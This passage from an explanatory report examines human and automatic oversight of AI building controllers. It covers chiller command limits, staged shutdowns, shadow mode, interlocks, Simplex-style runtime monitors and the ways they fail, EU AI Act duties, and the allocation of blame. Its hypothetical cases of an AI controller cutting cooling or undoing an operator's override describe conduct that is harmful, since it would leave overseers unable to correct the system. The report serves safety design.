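| 12:33:21 | 24 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

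High voltage made generators disconnect to avoid damage. Some of them had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage further. There was little room for error, because Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network and generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, according to Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

The remaining reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but manual switching was too slow for the operators to connect them in time. Beare and colleagues' 95% figure for a trained nuclear team's first action was 22 seconds at best, and the Spanish operators faced a cascade that nobody had seen before. According to pv magazine, they also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

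Automatic protection acted fast enough in Iberia but also failed to stop the blackout. When the frequency falls, the grid automatically disconnects customers so that demand matches the remaining supply. This happened in both Spain and Portugal, but the blackout was caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the current in the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so it may have made the problem worse. Better information might have let operators prevent the 2003 North American blackout, but operators in Iberia would have needed it before 12:32:57.

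The main dispute is over what the operators could have achieved before then. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, argued that its reactors had worked correctly, but that such fixed equipment can't replace the continuous voltage control that generators were required to provide. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the panel's findings support part of it, since some conventional generators didn't meet the requirements and many renewable plants ran in a mode that didn't respond to voltage. The panel also counted manual reactor switching among the causes and found no single root cause. It is hard to say whether connecting the other 42% of reactor capacity a few minutes earlier would have prevented the collapse or only delayed it.

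The collapse took less than half a minute, but restoring power took until 12:22 am in Portugal and until 4:00 am in Spain, more than 15 hours later.

### Could an AI controller have a hidden part in such a failure?

In Sydney, conventional controls failed to start the pumps. The accounts of the cooling failures in Virginia and Portsmouth don't link them to an AI controller. These cases show what operators face when cooling stops, but not how often AI controllers harm people or equipment in buildings. The closest direct evidence comes from trials such as those with Trane, but these measured violations of operating limits rather than harm, and experts were watching closely.

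A record with no serious incidents would prove little if it covered few buildings. If 100 buildings ran under AI control for a year without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 100 building-years (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, each building would have a serious incident about every 33 years on average, which would be unacceptable for a hospital.

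An AI controller could also contribute to a failure without appearing in any account of it. Suppose it raises the chilled-water setpoint from 7 °C to 9 °C to save energy, a sensible choice on most days. Then a voltage dip stops the chillers, which cannot restart once the water is above 20 °C. If the water warms by 0.3 °C a minute, technicians have about 37 minutes to restart them, instead of the 43 or so they would have had from 7 °C. Technicians who reach the roof after 40 minutes are too late because of the higher setpoint. An investigator would find a voltage dip, a locked-out chiller and a slow response, and might never ask why the water started two degrees warmer.

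An investigator looking for such a contribution would need a record of the setpoints before the failure and of whether a person, a schedule or the AI had chosen them. BACnet's priority array shows only current commands, so this history exists only if the building has logged it. The explanation for Sydney changed within three weeks, from too few staff to the wrong restart order, even though Microsoft had engineers to investigate and many customers demanding answers. An office tower that gets too warm one night is unlikely to receive that much attention.

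## Which designs let people or machines intervene earlier?

A bad command is easiest to stop before it has changed anything physical. Designers can build in several chances to stop it at that stage, some of which don't depend on a person noticing the problem.

A hypothetical building shows how these designs work. One plant with two chillers cools its offices and server room, and chiller 1 is out for repair. At 10 pm, a faulty flow meter makes the demand for cooling look close to zero, and an AI controller is about to shut down chiller 2 to save energy. Without a chiller, the water would warm from 7 °C by 0.3 °C a minute and reach the server room's 14 °C limit in about 23 minutes. Restarting the chiller takes 12 minutes, so an operator would have about 11 minutes to notice the shutdown and begin the restart.

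### Limits on what the AI can command

The simplest protection is the rule mentioned earlier, that at least one chiller must always run. With this rule, the BAS rejects the shutdown even though nobody has noticed the faulty flow meter. This kind of rule is dependable because it applies to the command itself. A limit on a command's effects, such as the water temperature 15 minutes later, relies on a prediction. The filter in the trials with Trane relied on this kind of prediction.

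*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a similar rule in an occupied house. A fixed software layer rejected any thermostat setpoint below 17 °C, whichever method had chosen it. The paper credits this layer with keeping the house from reaching unsafe temperatures, but a minimum setpoint can't warm a house if the heating has failed.

Other researchers instead train the software to avoid breaking limits. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, describes software that decides which chillers run. The software receives a large negative reward for breaking what the study calls hard constraints and a softer penalty for frequent switching. According to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, such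 penalties don't guarantee safety at every step.

The rule about the last chiller does not cover other ways the AI could cause the same result. On a hot afternoon with both chillers running, the AI could stop one and leave the other unable to carry the load. It could also keep chiller 2 running but raise its water setpoint to 15 °C. Each of these actions needs its own limit. The rule must also check that a chiller is running, for example from its motor current, because a tripped chiller may still have a command to run.

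### Slower and staged commands

Limiting how fast a setting can change gives people time to notice a mistake. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe an AI controller for chilled-water valves in hotels. Every five minutes, it can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points:

new position = last position + requested change (limited to ±10).

Closing a fully open valve takes about 50 minutes. The software measures each change from the last command that took effect, even if an operator issued it, so the AI can't immediately return the valve to its old position after an override.

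A chiller is either on or off, so this limit wouldn't make the shutdown gradual, but it would help with the setpoint. If the AI can raise the setpoint by only 0.5 °C every five minutes, going from 7 °C to 14 °C takes 70 minutes, and an alarm at 9 °C leaves 50 minutes to intervene. But the limit also slows corrections. In the hotels, a valve that the AI has closed by mistake takes another 50 minutes to reopen under AI control. Designers can allow faster changes in the safe direction if they know which direction that is. More cooling protects a server room but could damage vaccines that mustn't freeze.

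For equipment that is either on or off, a staged command is more useful. The BAS holds the shutdown for ten minutes and displays it to the operator, who can cancel it before the equipment stops, as with the abort switch on a gas suppression system. If nobody is watching at 10 pm, the hold only delays the shutdown. The designer therefore has to decide what happens when nobody responds. For a chiller that cools servers, the safer choice is to cancel the shutdown.

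A staged shutdown can also test whether the AI is right. Suppose chiller 2 is fully loaded and the BAS first cuts its output by half. If the building needed almost no cooling, the water would stay at 7 °C. But the flow meter is wrong and the building still needs cooling, so the water warms by 0.15 °C a minute and reaches 8.5 °C after ten minutes. The BAS then cancels the shutdown and returns the chiller to full output without the 12-minute restart. This test misses problems that develop later, such as a nightly backup that increases the server load from midnight.

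### Trial operation without actuation

Before an AI controller operates any equipment, the owner can run it in shadow mode, in which it calculates and logs commands but the equipment does not carry them out. An engineer who read the log the next morning would see the order to stop chiller 2 at 10 pm, wonder why, and probably find the faulty flow meter.

Ali and colleagues' controller has run in shadow mode on 104 hotel units since September 2026. It generally called for more cooling when rooms were warmer, as it should, but its commands for the fan-coil units in individual rooms swung between extremes. The trial also showed that the fans in these units were off in 23% of the readings, although the historical data recorded them as always on. Shadow mode was worth the delay because it revealed these problems before the AI controlled any valves.

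But shadow mode can't show the effects of commands that aren't carried out. In the example, chiller 2 keeps running and the water stays cold, so the trial never tests the AI's prediction that stopping the chiller is safe. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that only a trial with real control can show whether their AI outperforms the existing controls. Their software can promote a unit to active status after as little as five hours, less than a full night, if the predicted rate of violations is below 40%. A separate setting must also allow commands to reach the valve.

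A model can also forecast temperatures well without understanding what the controls do. In ordinary operating data, cooling runs hardest when rooms are hot, so a model may learn to associate cooling with heat. In *ThermoForce*, Wang (2026) tested several models on simulated buildings. In a cold climate, the model with the best forecasts had a typical error of 0.76 °C. Its error in predicting how much a change in heating would alter the temperature was 1.36 °C, nearly twice that of Wang's own model. In a hot climate, the same type of model predicted the direction of cooling's effect correctly only 1% of the time. The cold-climate result is more worrying because the forecasts looked good, whereas the hot-climate forecasts were poor enough that an ordinary check might have exposed the problem.

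Wang's model learned the effects of the controls from one to three days of deliberate changes to them. In the example, an engineer could wait until chiller 1 is back in service, then briefly stop chiller 2 on a cool afternoon and compare the water temperature with the AI's prediction.

### Approval for rare actions

Requiring human approval before a system acts makes sense for the few actions whose effects are hard to undo. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) recommend approval for high-consequence actions in critical infrastructure, and automatic action where people are too slow, such as when stopping a cascade of electrical failures. They base these recommendations on earlier research and standards and don't test them.

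The AI could adjust setpoints within its limits but need approval to stop the last running chiller. If this comes up twice a month, an engineer can spend ten minutes on each request. If nobody replies, the chiller keeps running. At 50 kW for nine hours and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that wastes at most $90, much less than damaged servers would cost.

The engineer approving the shutdown won't catch the mistake if the request shows only the flow reading, because the shutdown will look sensible. The engineer needs evidence from another source, such as the servers' electricity use. If the servers are drawing 200 kW, the building needs cooling whatever the flow meter reads.

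### Interlocks

An interlock outside the software can enforce the rule about the last chiller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the term for mechanisms that prevent two incompatible states from occurring together, such as a lift moving while its doors are open. An electrician could wire a relay that passes the stop signal to chiller 2 only while a sensor detects that chiller 1's motor is running. The relay still works if a software update deletes the rule or the AI writes its command at the wrong priority level.

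Chillers already have interlocks, but these protect the chiller rather than the servers. If water stops flowing through a chiller, a flow switch shuts it down, because the water inside could freeze and split the tubes. If the AI stops the pump and leaves the chiller on, the flow switch therefore turns the chiller off, and the server room still loses its cooling.

An interlock may go years without acting, so a fault in it can go unnoticed. If dangerous faults occur at a rate of λ per year and someone tests the interlock every T years, the average probability that it fails when needed is roughly λT/2. With one fault every 50 years and a yearly test, that is 1%. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average over the decade is about 10%, no better than the failure probability planners usually assume for a human operator.

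### Handing over while the fallback can still recover

Runtime assurance monitors the condition of the plant, because rules about individual commands can't cover every way to overheat a server room. It replaces or corrects the main controller's commands when necessary to keep the plant safe. In a design called Simplex, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the plant, a simple verified controller is on standby, and verified logic switches between them.

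The main controller can also be a person, with an automatic system as the backup. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

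The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover, which may be long before the plant breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer save it. In the chiller example, the fallback restarts chiller 2, and the monitor should hand over when

T + r × (restart time + time until the next check) ≥ Tlimit,

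where T is the water temperature and r is the rate of warming without a chiller. If the monitor checks every five minutes, it hands over at 14 − 0.3 × (12 + 5) = 8.9 °C.

| Water temperature | Within the 14 °C limit? | Highest temperature if the restart begins now |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 °C | yes | 12.5 °C |
| 10.4 °C | yes | 14.0 °C |
| 11.0 °C | yes | 14.6 °C, too late |

Checking every minute would raise the handover temperature to 10.1 °C and give the AI more freedom. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin, based on how far the system could move in one time step.

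The monitor should also use this condition to refuse some shutdowns outright. If the water warms by 0.5 °C a minute on a hot afternoon, the handover temperature is 5.5 °C, but the water is already at 7 °C. A shutdown would also be unsafe if chiller 2 had to rest for 20 minutes before its 12-minute restart, because the water would pass 14 °C before the restart finished.

After a handover, the system needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI took over again as soon as the water fell to 8.8 °C, it could stop the chiller again, and repeated starts would wear out the compressor. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs that keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person assessing the problem. In the example, someone would have to repair the flow meter first.

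The hotel system has a weaker form of this protection. It takes a unit off AI control when the measured rate of violations reaches 60%, by which time guests may have been uncomfortable for hours. That delay might be acceptable in a hotel room, but not in a server room.

Simplex works only if the fallback does. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller, so it wouldn't help if chiller 2 failed to restart. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) adds that the switching logic depends on how engineers define the conditions from which the fallback can recover. The switch comes too late if that definition is too optimistic, and the AI hardly ever runs if it is too cautious.

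The monitor can also reject a good plan. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that such systems evaluate the main controller's plan short-sightedly, based on what the backup could do. Suppose the AI is about to switch from the chiller to cold night air, and this would hold the water at 10 °C. A monitor whose only fallback is to restart the chiller would still take over at 8.9 °C, wasting some energy.

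Hobbs and colleagues list applications mostly in aircraft, spacecraft, vehicles and robots, and none in buildings. The approach could still suit newer building AI, because the monitor doesn't need to know how the AI reaches its decisions. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of language models for HVAC and rated none ready for deployment. They consider field testing, safety architecture and governance bigger obstacles than the models' abilities.

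### Detecting when a building model is wrong

A monitor can also switch to the fallback when changes in the building make the AI's model of it unreliable. *Adapting to Change* (2025) examines two such changes, retrofits and shifts in occupancy. In its data, a retrofit always led to a large drop in energy demand, so a model trained beforehand would overestimate how much energy the building needs.

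*Intelligent Building Automation and Energy Optimization* (2026), a largely conceptual preprint that has not been peer reviewed, warns that models can remain "confidently incorrect" after such changes. It recommends checking for unusual inputs, growing prediction errors, and worsening comfort or energy use.

In the chiller example, prediction errors give no warning before the shutdown, because the water stays at the predicted 7 °C as long as chiller 2 runs. Five minutes after the shutdown, the model still predicts 7 °C but the water is at 8.5 °C. An automatic check that compares the two could restart the chiller then, with about six minutes to spare. A check on the inputs could act before the shutdown, because a reading of almost no cooling demand is suspicious while the servers are running.

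*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty rises where it has little data, to measure how unfamiliar conditions are. If the training data include few warm evenings with such low demand, the uncertainty is high and the fallback can take over. But like the filter in the trials with Trane, this method can miss a sensor fault that was already present in the training data.

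A fallback that takes over whenever the AI is uncertain can leave the AI with little to do. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tested such a fallback on an electricity distribution network. At one setting, it closed 94.0% of the gap in the penalty for violating limits in critical situations, but it took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. If a building needed its fallback that often, the AI might not save enough energy to pay for itself.

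### Can automatic protection do harm?

Automatic protection reacts equally fast at any hour, which few building operators can do, but it may act when nothing is wrong. The designers of the F-16's system for preventing ground collisions ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. They measured when pilots felt they had to pull up, and counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance if pilots still had 1.5 seconds or more to avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection when they needed it.

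The acceptable number of needless trips depends on their consequences. Hobbs and colleagues note that false alarms matter less for lift doors, because people can usually take the stairs. In the chiller example, suppose the monitor makes four needless restarts a year, each costing $100 in energy and wear. If it also prevents $50,000 of damage to the servers once every ten years, it saves an average of $5,000 a year and costs $400. If the plant cooled only offices and the monitor prevented a $2,000 loss once a decade, it would save an average of $200 a year, which is less than it costs.

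The monitor may also share a faulty sensor with the AI. If the water temperature sensor is stuck at 7 °C, the reading never reaches the monitor's handover temperature. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can repeat the planner's error if both use the same corrupted data. One remedy is to install three sensors and act when at least two detect a problem. If the sensors err independently, and each misses 5% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 2% of safe checks, as in the earlier alarm example, this rule reduces misses to about 0.7% and false alarms to about 0.1%.

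Automatic protection can also block an operator who is right. If refrigerant leaks from chiller 2 into the plant room, an engineer may need to stop the chiller immediately, even though it is the last one running. The relay should therefore block the AI and the ordinary schedules, but not the emergency stop button.

Safety engineers disagree about how much more power operators should have. F-16 pilots can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, whereas Britain's nuclear regulator doesn't want operators to disable a working safety system in the first half hour of an emergency. Both positions make sense, because a conscious pilot can see the ground, while a reactor crew may still be trying to work out what has happened. An engineer beside the leaking chiller can see the problem, as the pilot can, and should be able to stop the chiller alone. A contractor looking at a single screen from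 home is more like the reactor crew, and should probably need a second person's agreement to disable the monitor.

### Who else may stop the AI, and for how long?

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes giving city officials and a civic board with community representatives the power to pause automated systems, including those in buildings. Any resident could request a pause.

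| Who can pause the AI | Reason | Maximum pause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Municipal controller | fairness, accessibility or service falls short of an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board | serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

Software would monitor the system and check it against thresholds that each community sets. Mushkani suggests, for example, acting when one group suffers at least 1.2 times as much harm as everyone else, relative to each group's baseline, or loses access to a service for 30 minutes in a day. Another example is a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours, or about one every 14 months, which would be very hard to estimate from a single building's records.

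During a pause, the system runs in a fallback mode that engineers have already tested. For buildings, this mode keeps occupied rooms between 20 °C and 24 °C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. It also stops the heating from being turned down at night while older people or other protected groups are present.

Mushkani simulated a community centre on a cold day. A schedule turned the heating down at 8 pm, although older people stayed until 10 pm. An override removed two hours of discomfort and used an extra 77 kWh, about 1.1% of the building's energy use. That is a good trade, but all the data are synthetic, and the simulation assumes that staff know people are still there and act in time. If staff waited for someone to complain of the cold, some discomfort would remain.

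The simulation also tests a comfort problem, not an emergency. In the chiller example, only the duty engineer could act within 11 minutes. A civic board is better suited to recurring problems, such as an AI that keeps turning down the heating before evening classes end.

Time limits keep people from leaving an override on for months, but they can also restart the AI before the fault is fixed. If the engineer pauses the AI at 10 pm because of the faulty flow meter, the pause ends at 2 am. Mushkani requires staff to log and review each stop, but the repair may take days. Unless the AI stays off until someone has fixed the meter, it could shut down chiller 2 again while everyone is asleep.

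## What do laws and safety rules require, and who is responsible?

European law will soon require some AI systems to have a human override, but it doesn't specify how quickly the override must work. The main law is the EU AI Act of 2024, which imposes its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, usually the vendor that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In a building, the deployer would normally be the owner or the company that runs the equipment.

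### What must the vendor provide?

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must either build in the means of oversight or specify what the deployer should put in place. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. These abilities are required "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much of each a given system needs is open to argument.

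The power to reverse an output is limited because a building controller's output is a command, not the command's effect on the building. An operator who changes a setpoint therefore arguably satisfies that part of the article even if the server room is already too hot.

The stop requirement is more demanding because it covers the state the system is left in. If an AI controller stops but its last setpoint stays in the BAS, the plant may still run into problems. A sensible provider would clear the AI's commands and return the plant to its ordinary rules. A button that also stopped the chillers might suit an empty office, but it would cut off cooling to a server room on the same pipes.

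A regulator could argue that an override that always comes too late breaks Article 14, because nobody can "effectively" oversee a data hall that overheats in seven minutes if they need fifteen to respond. A vendor could reply that the article doesn't mention time, and that vendors rarely know how quickly a customer's chillers restart or how far away its engineer lives. The regulator's argument seems stronger, since the vendor can at least tell the customer how fast a person would have to respond. No court has decided the question, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

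Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't ban fully automatic operation. An owner may therefore use an automatic shutdown that acts before any person could, as long as people can oversee the system as a whole.

### What must the building owner do?

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers before using the system at their workplace. If the deployer has reason to believe the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Suspending an AI controller is only practical if the building still has working conventional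 controls.

Authority is probably the hardest of these for an owner to provide. In Sydney in 2023, the chillers restarted only after staff began switching off servers, which a cooling engineer may not have permission to do. An owner who gives the engineer a password and a phone but not that permission would struggle to show that the engineer had the necessary authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often assume an organisation chart satisfies the requirement, but a chart can show who reports to whom without showing who may shut down a server hall at night.

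Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. One owner could keep an engineer on site and another could rely on a contractor 40 miles away, as long as each can carry out the oversight measures the provider specified.

### Which building systems are high-risk?

Most AI that controls office comfort will fall outside these duties. A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a regulated product or if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure.

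Under the product route, AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as a lift, a gas appliance or pressure equipment, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. A manufacturer can't avoid high-risk status by using an option to do its own assessment under harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

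AI counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it still counts if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Software that plans heating around a household's habits doesn't count if the worst result of a failure is discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission adds that smart door locks and thermostats may sometimes count, particularly where children or vulnerable people use them.

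The critical infrastructure route covers safety components used in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that the AI must directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, and that its user must be an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. The law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from McCann FitzGerald, notes that the same system is out of scope if an organisation without that status uses it. "Heating supply" is therefore more likely to cover a company that pipes hot water to a whole district than an office with its own boiler.

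The table applies the draft to some hypothetical systems.

| AI system | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoints in an ordinary office | no | failure causes discomfort or higher bills |
| Lift doors, including obstacle detection | yes | failure could injure someone |
| Combustion control in a gas boiler | depends on the design | failure might cause carbon monoxide or fire |
| Fire alarm control in a designated cloud data centre | yes | it directly protects people and the building |
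| Energy-saving cooling in the same data centre | probably not | its purpose is efficiency |
| Protective shutdown at a designated district heating company | yes | it directly prevents physical harm |

The entry for data-centre cooling is the most debatable. The draft excludes software that only optimises efficiency or cost, yet a bad command from such software can stop the cooling and damage servers. The Act's definition of a safety component includes systems whose failure endangers property, so this software may still count as one. The European Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. This gives owners with independent interlocks a better case for staying outside the rules, which makes sense if the interlocks work.

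Hospitals are another gap, because EU law on critical organisations includes the health sector but the AI Act's infrastructure list doesn't. An AI controller that runs a hospital's chillers would therefore usually qualify as high-risk only through the product route, even if operating theatres depend on the cooling.

The rules are also unclear about software that only advises people. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. A similar tool is not high-risk when operators check the anomalies and the tool only adds to the information they use to decide. Since people make the decision in both examples, an AI alarm filter in a designated data centre could plausibly count as high-risk or not.

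### When do the duties begin?

The duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, set both dates, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

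Only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the updated edition of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legal 500 reports that the Commission hadn't adopted its final classification guidelines by 20 November 2026, so the boundaries in the table could change. Courts won't be bound by the guidelines even once they are final.

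The Act applies to a high-risk system that enters service before its deadline only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A district heating company could therefore install an AI safety system in November 2027 and run the same design for years without these duties. For controllers that keep learning, whether the Act applies may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

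### Machines and operational technology

The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers machines such as fans and pumps, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It binds manufacturers, not the engineer on duty. It requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour can evolve through machine learning, but a cloud service that only suggests a cheaper fan speed would not normally be a safety component.

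The regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. It makes an exception where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. By contrast, releasing a BACnet override can immediately put the AI's latest command into effect.

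The European Commission's draft guidelines treat AI safety components in the Machinery Regulation's higher-risk categories as high-risk under the AI Act too. But Article 14, which requires human oversight, may not apply to them. The AI Act applies its full requirements to products listed in Section A of Annex I and only a few provisions to those in Section B. The original Act listed machinery in Section A, but the guidelines predate the final Omnibus, so a manufacturer should check the amended annex.

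In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, including building automation. The agencies recommend keeping people involved in important decisions, designing systems to fail safely, and asking vendors how their products use AI. They also warn that staff may lose manual skills, and strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. The advice suits buildings well, but it is voluntary and written mainly for critical infrastructure.

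### Does any rule set a response time or a staffing level?

None of the AI rules requires a person to respond within a certain number of minutes or sets the size of a night shift.

| Rule | Legal force | Response time for operators | Staffing level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | binding from the deferred dates | none | none for building plant |
| Machinery Regulation | binding from January 2027 | none | none |
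| Commission's classification guidelines | draft, not binding | none | none |
| CISA and partner agencies' guidance | voluntary | none | none |

The AI Act sets a minimum number of people for human oversight in one case. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification by a high-risk remote biometric system before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. This could matter for a building that uses face recognition to pick people out of a crowd, but it doesn't require a building to have two engineers on duty overnight.

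Codes that governments adopt into law can be more specific, though they usually address older hazards. Fire codes, for example, set timings for equipment such as gas suppression systems. Some states and cities require a licensed operator to attend large steam boilers. Alarm standards set target alarm rates for operators, but are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

ISO, the international standards body, has also published technical documents with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Sharma and Pursiainen describe one on safety functions that surround AI-controlled equipment and another on whether people can observe a system and take control in time. An owner could write these ideas into a contract, for example by requiring the vendor to demonstrate at handover that the plant stays within its limits if nobody responds for 30 minutes.

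### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

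One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the panel had misled them. A BAS screen that shows the command sent to a fan instead of the fan's actual state can mislead a building engineer in the same way.

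The hypothetical chiller from the previous section shows how this could happen in a building. A faulty flow meter causes the AI to stop the only working chiller at 10 pm, and someone has to begin the restart by 10:11 to protect the servers. Suppose the alarm is set at 10 °C and the BAS waits five minutes before sending it. The water reaches 10 °C at 10:10, so the on-call engineer receives a text at 10:15, four minutes after the deadline, and answers at 10:32.

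The log would show an alarm, 17 minutes without a response, and damaged servers. An investigator could easily write "operator failed to respond in time", even though an immediate response would not have prevented the damage.

The building owner had much more control. The owner chose the alarm setting and the delay, left the site unattended, and let the AI run the plant with only one working chiller. An alarm set at 8 °C with no delay would have gone out at 10:03, giving an engineer on site about eight minutes to respond. The vendor's software accepted a reading of almost no cooling demand while the servers were running, and it could stop the last chiller. If the vendor had assured the owner that an operator could override the AI at any time, the assurance would have been true but would not have helped the engineer.

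Articles 14 and 26 probably wouldn't help the engineer, because an ordinary office with a server room is unlikely to be critical infrastructure. Compensation would depend mainly on contracts, insurance and the general law of negligence. In many countries, an employer has to pay for an employee's careless mistakes at work, so she might owe nothing, though she could still lose her job. A self-employed contractor would have less protection.

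The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of negligence. But they compensate only individuals, for injury and damage to private property, and exclude property used only for business. A person injured by a faulty controller could claim under these rules, but a business whose servers were damaged would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which the vendor probably drafted.

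According to Legal 500's explanation of the draft guidelines, a vendor can't avoid high-risk status by restricting uses in its terms of use if its marketing promotes high-risk uses. Owners can also take on a vendor's duties. For example, an owner who buys an energy optimiser and repurposes it as a safety shutdown for critical infrastructure may become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act.

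### The case for a named operator

Naming one responsible operator has advantages. When a vendor, a controls contractor, an owner and an engineer share a system, each can assume that another is watching it. In Ohio in 2003, IT staff restarted the alarm server without asking the control room whether the alarms worked. A named person with authority would at least have had a reason to ask. A named operator can also prepare for the job and demand better equipment beforehand. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give that pilot the final say over its operation.

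People can also take Elish's argument too far by using it to excuse carelessness. If an engineer on site hears a clear alarm with an hour to spare and ignores it, she deserves some of the blame even if the AI caused the problem.

A pilot can refuse to take off in a faulty aircraft, but a night engineer usually takes over whatever the day shift left running. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert warns that many people assume human oversight solves every problem and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it. Naming an operator on a form makes this complacency worse if someone else holds the authority.

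A better arrangement would make different people responsible for different decisions. The engineer could be responsible for how she responds to alarms that leave her enough time to act. A manager would be responsible for the decision to run the AI overnight with one chiller out for repair. That was the decision that mattered in the example, and the manager could have made it in the afternoon.

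## Under what conditions does a person have real control?

An engineer can have the password, the authority and the job of overseeing a system and still be unable to prevent any damage. This is nominal control, where the person has the formal power to intervene but can't use it in time, with understanding or effectively. Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed criteria for distinguishing nominal from real control. They developed these mostly for weapons, courts and hospitals, so applying them to building systems takes some interpretation.

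### What does the person need?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has all of the following:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to know which action would reduce the risk, and when
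- self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, the wish to do the job properly

Causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An override that changes the setpoint immediately but cools the servers only after they have overheated is arguably also a pseudo-option, because the definition of causal power covers a system's effects as well as the system itself.

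People can lack self-control through no fault of their own, for example when they are severely short of sleep or when the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Conflicting roles can also compromise a person's intentions. A facilities manager whose bonus depends on energy savings has a reason not to override energy-saving software, even when a room is getting too warm.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given situation requires. In a building, physical conditions partly determine the answer, since a response that takes longer than the harm takes to develop isn't effective enough, however alert the operator is.

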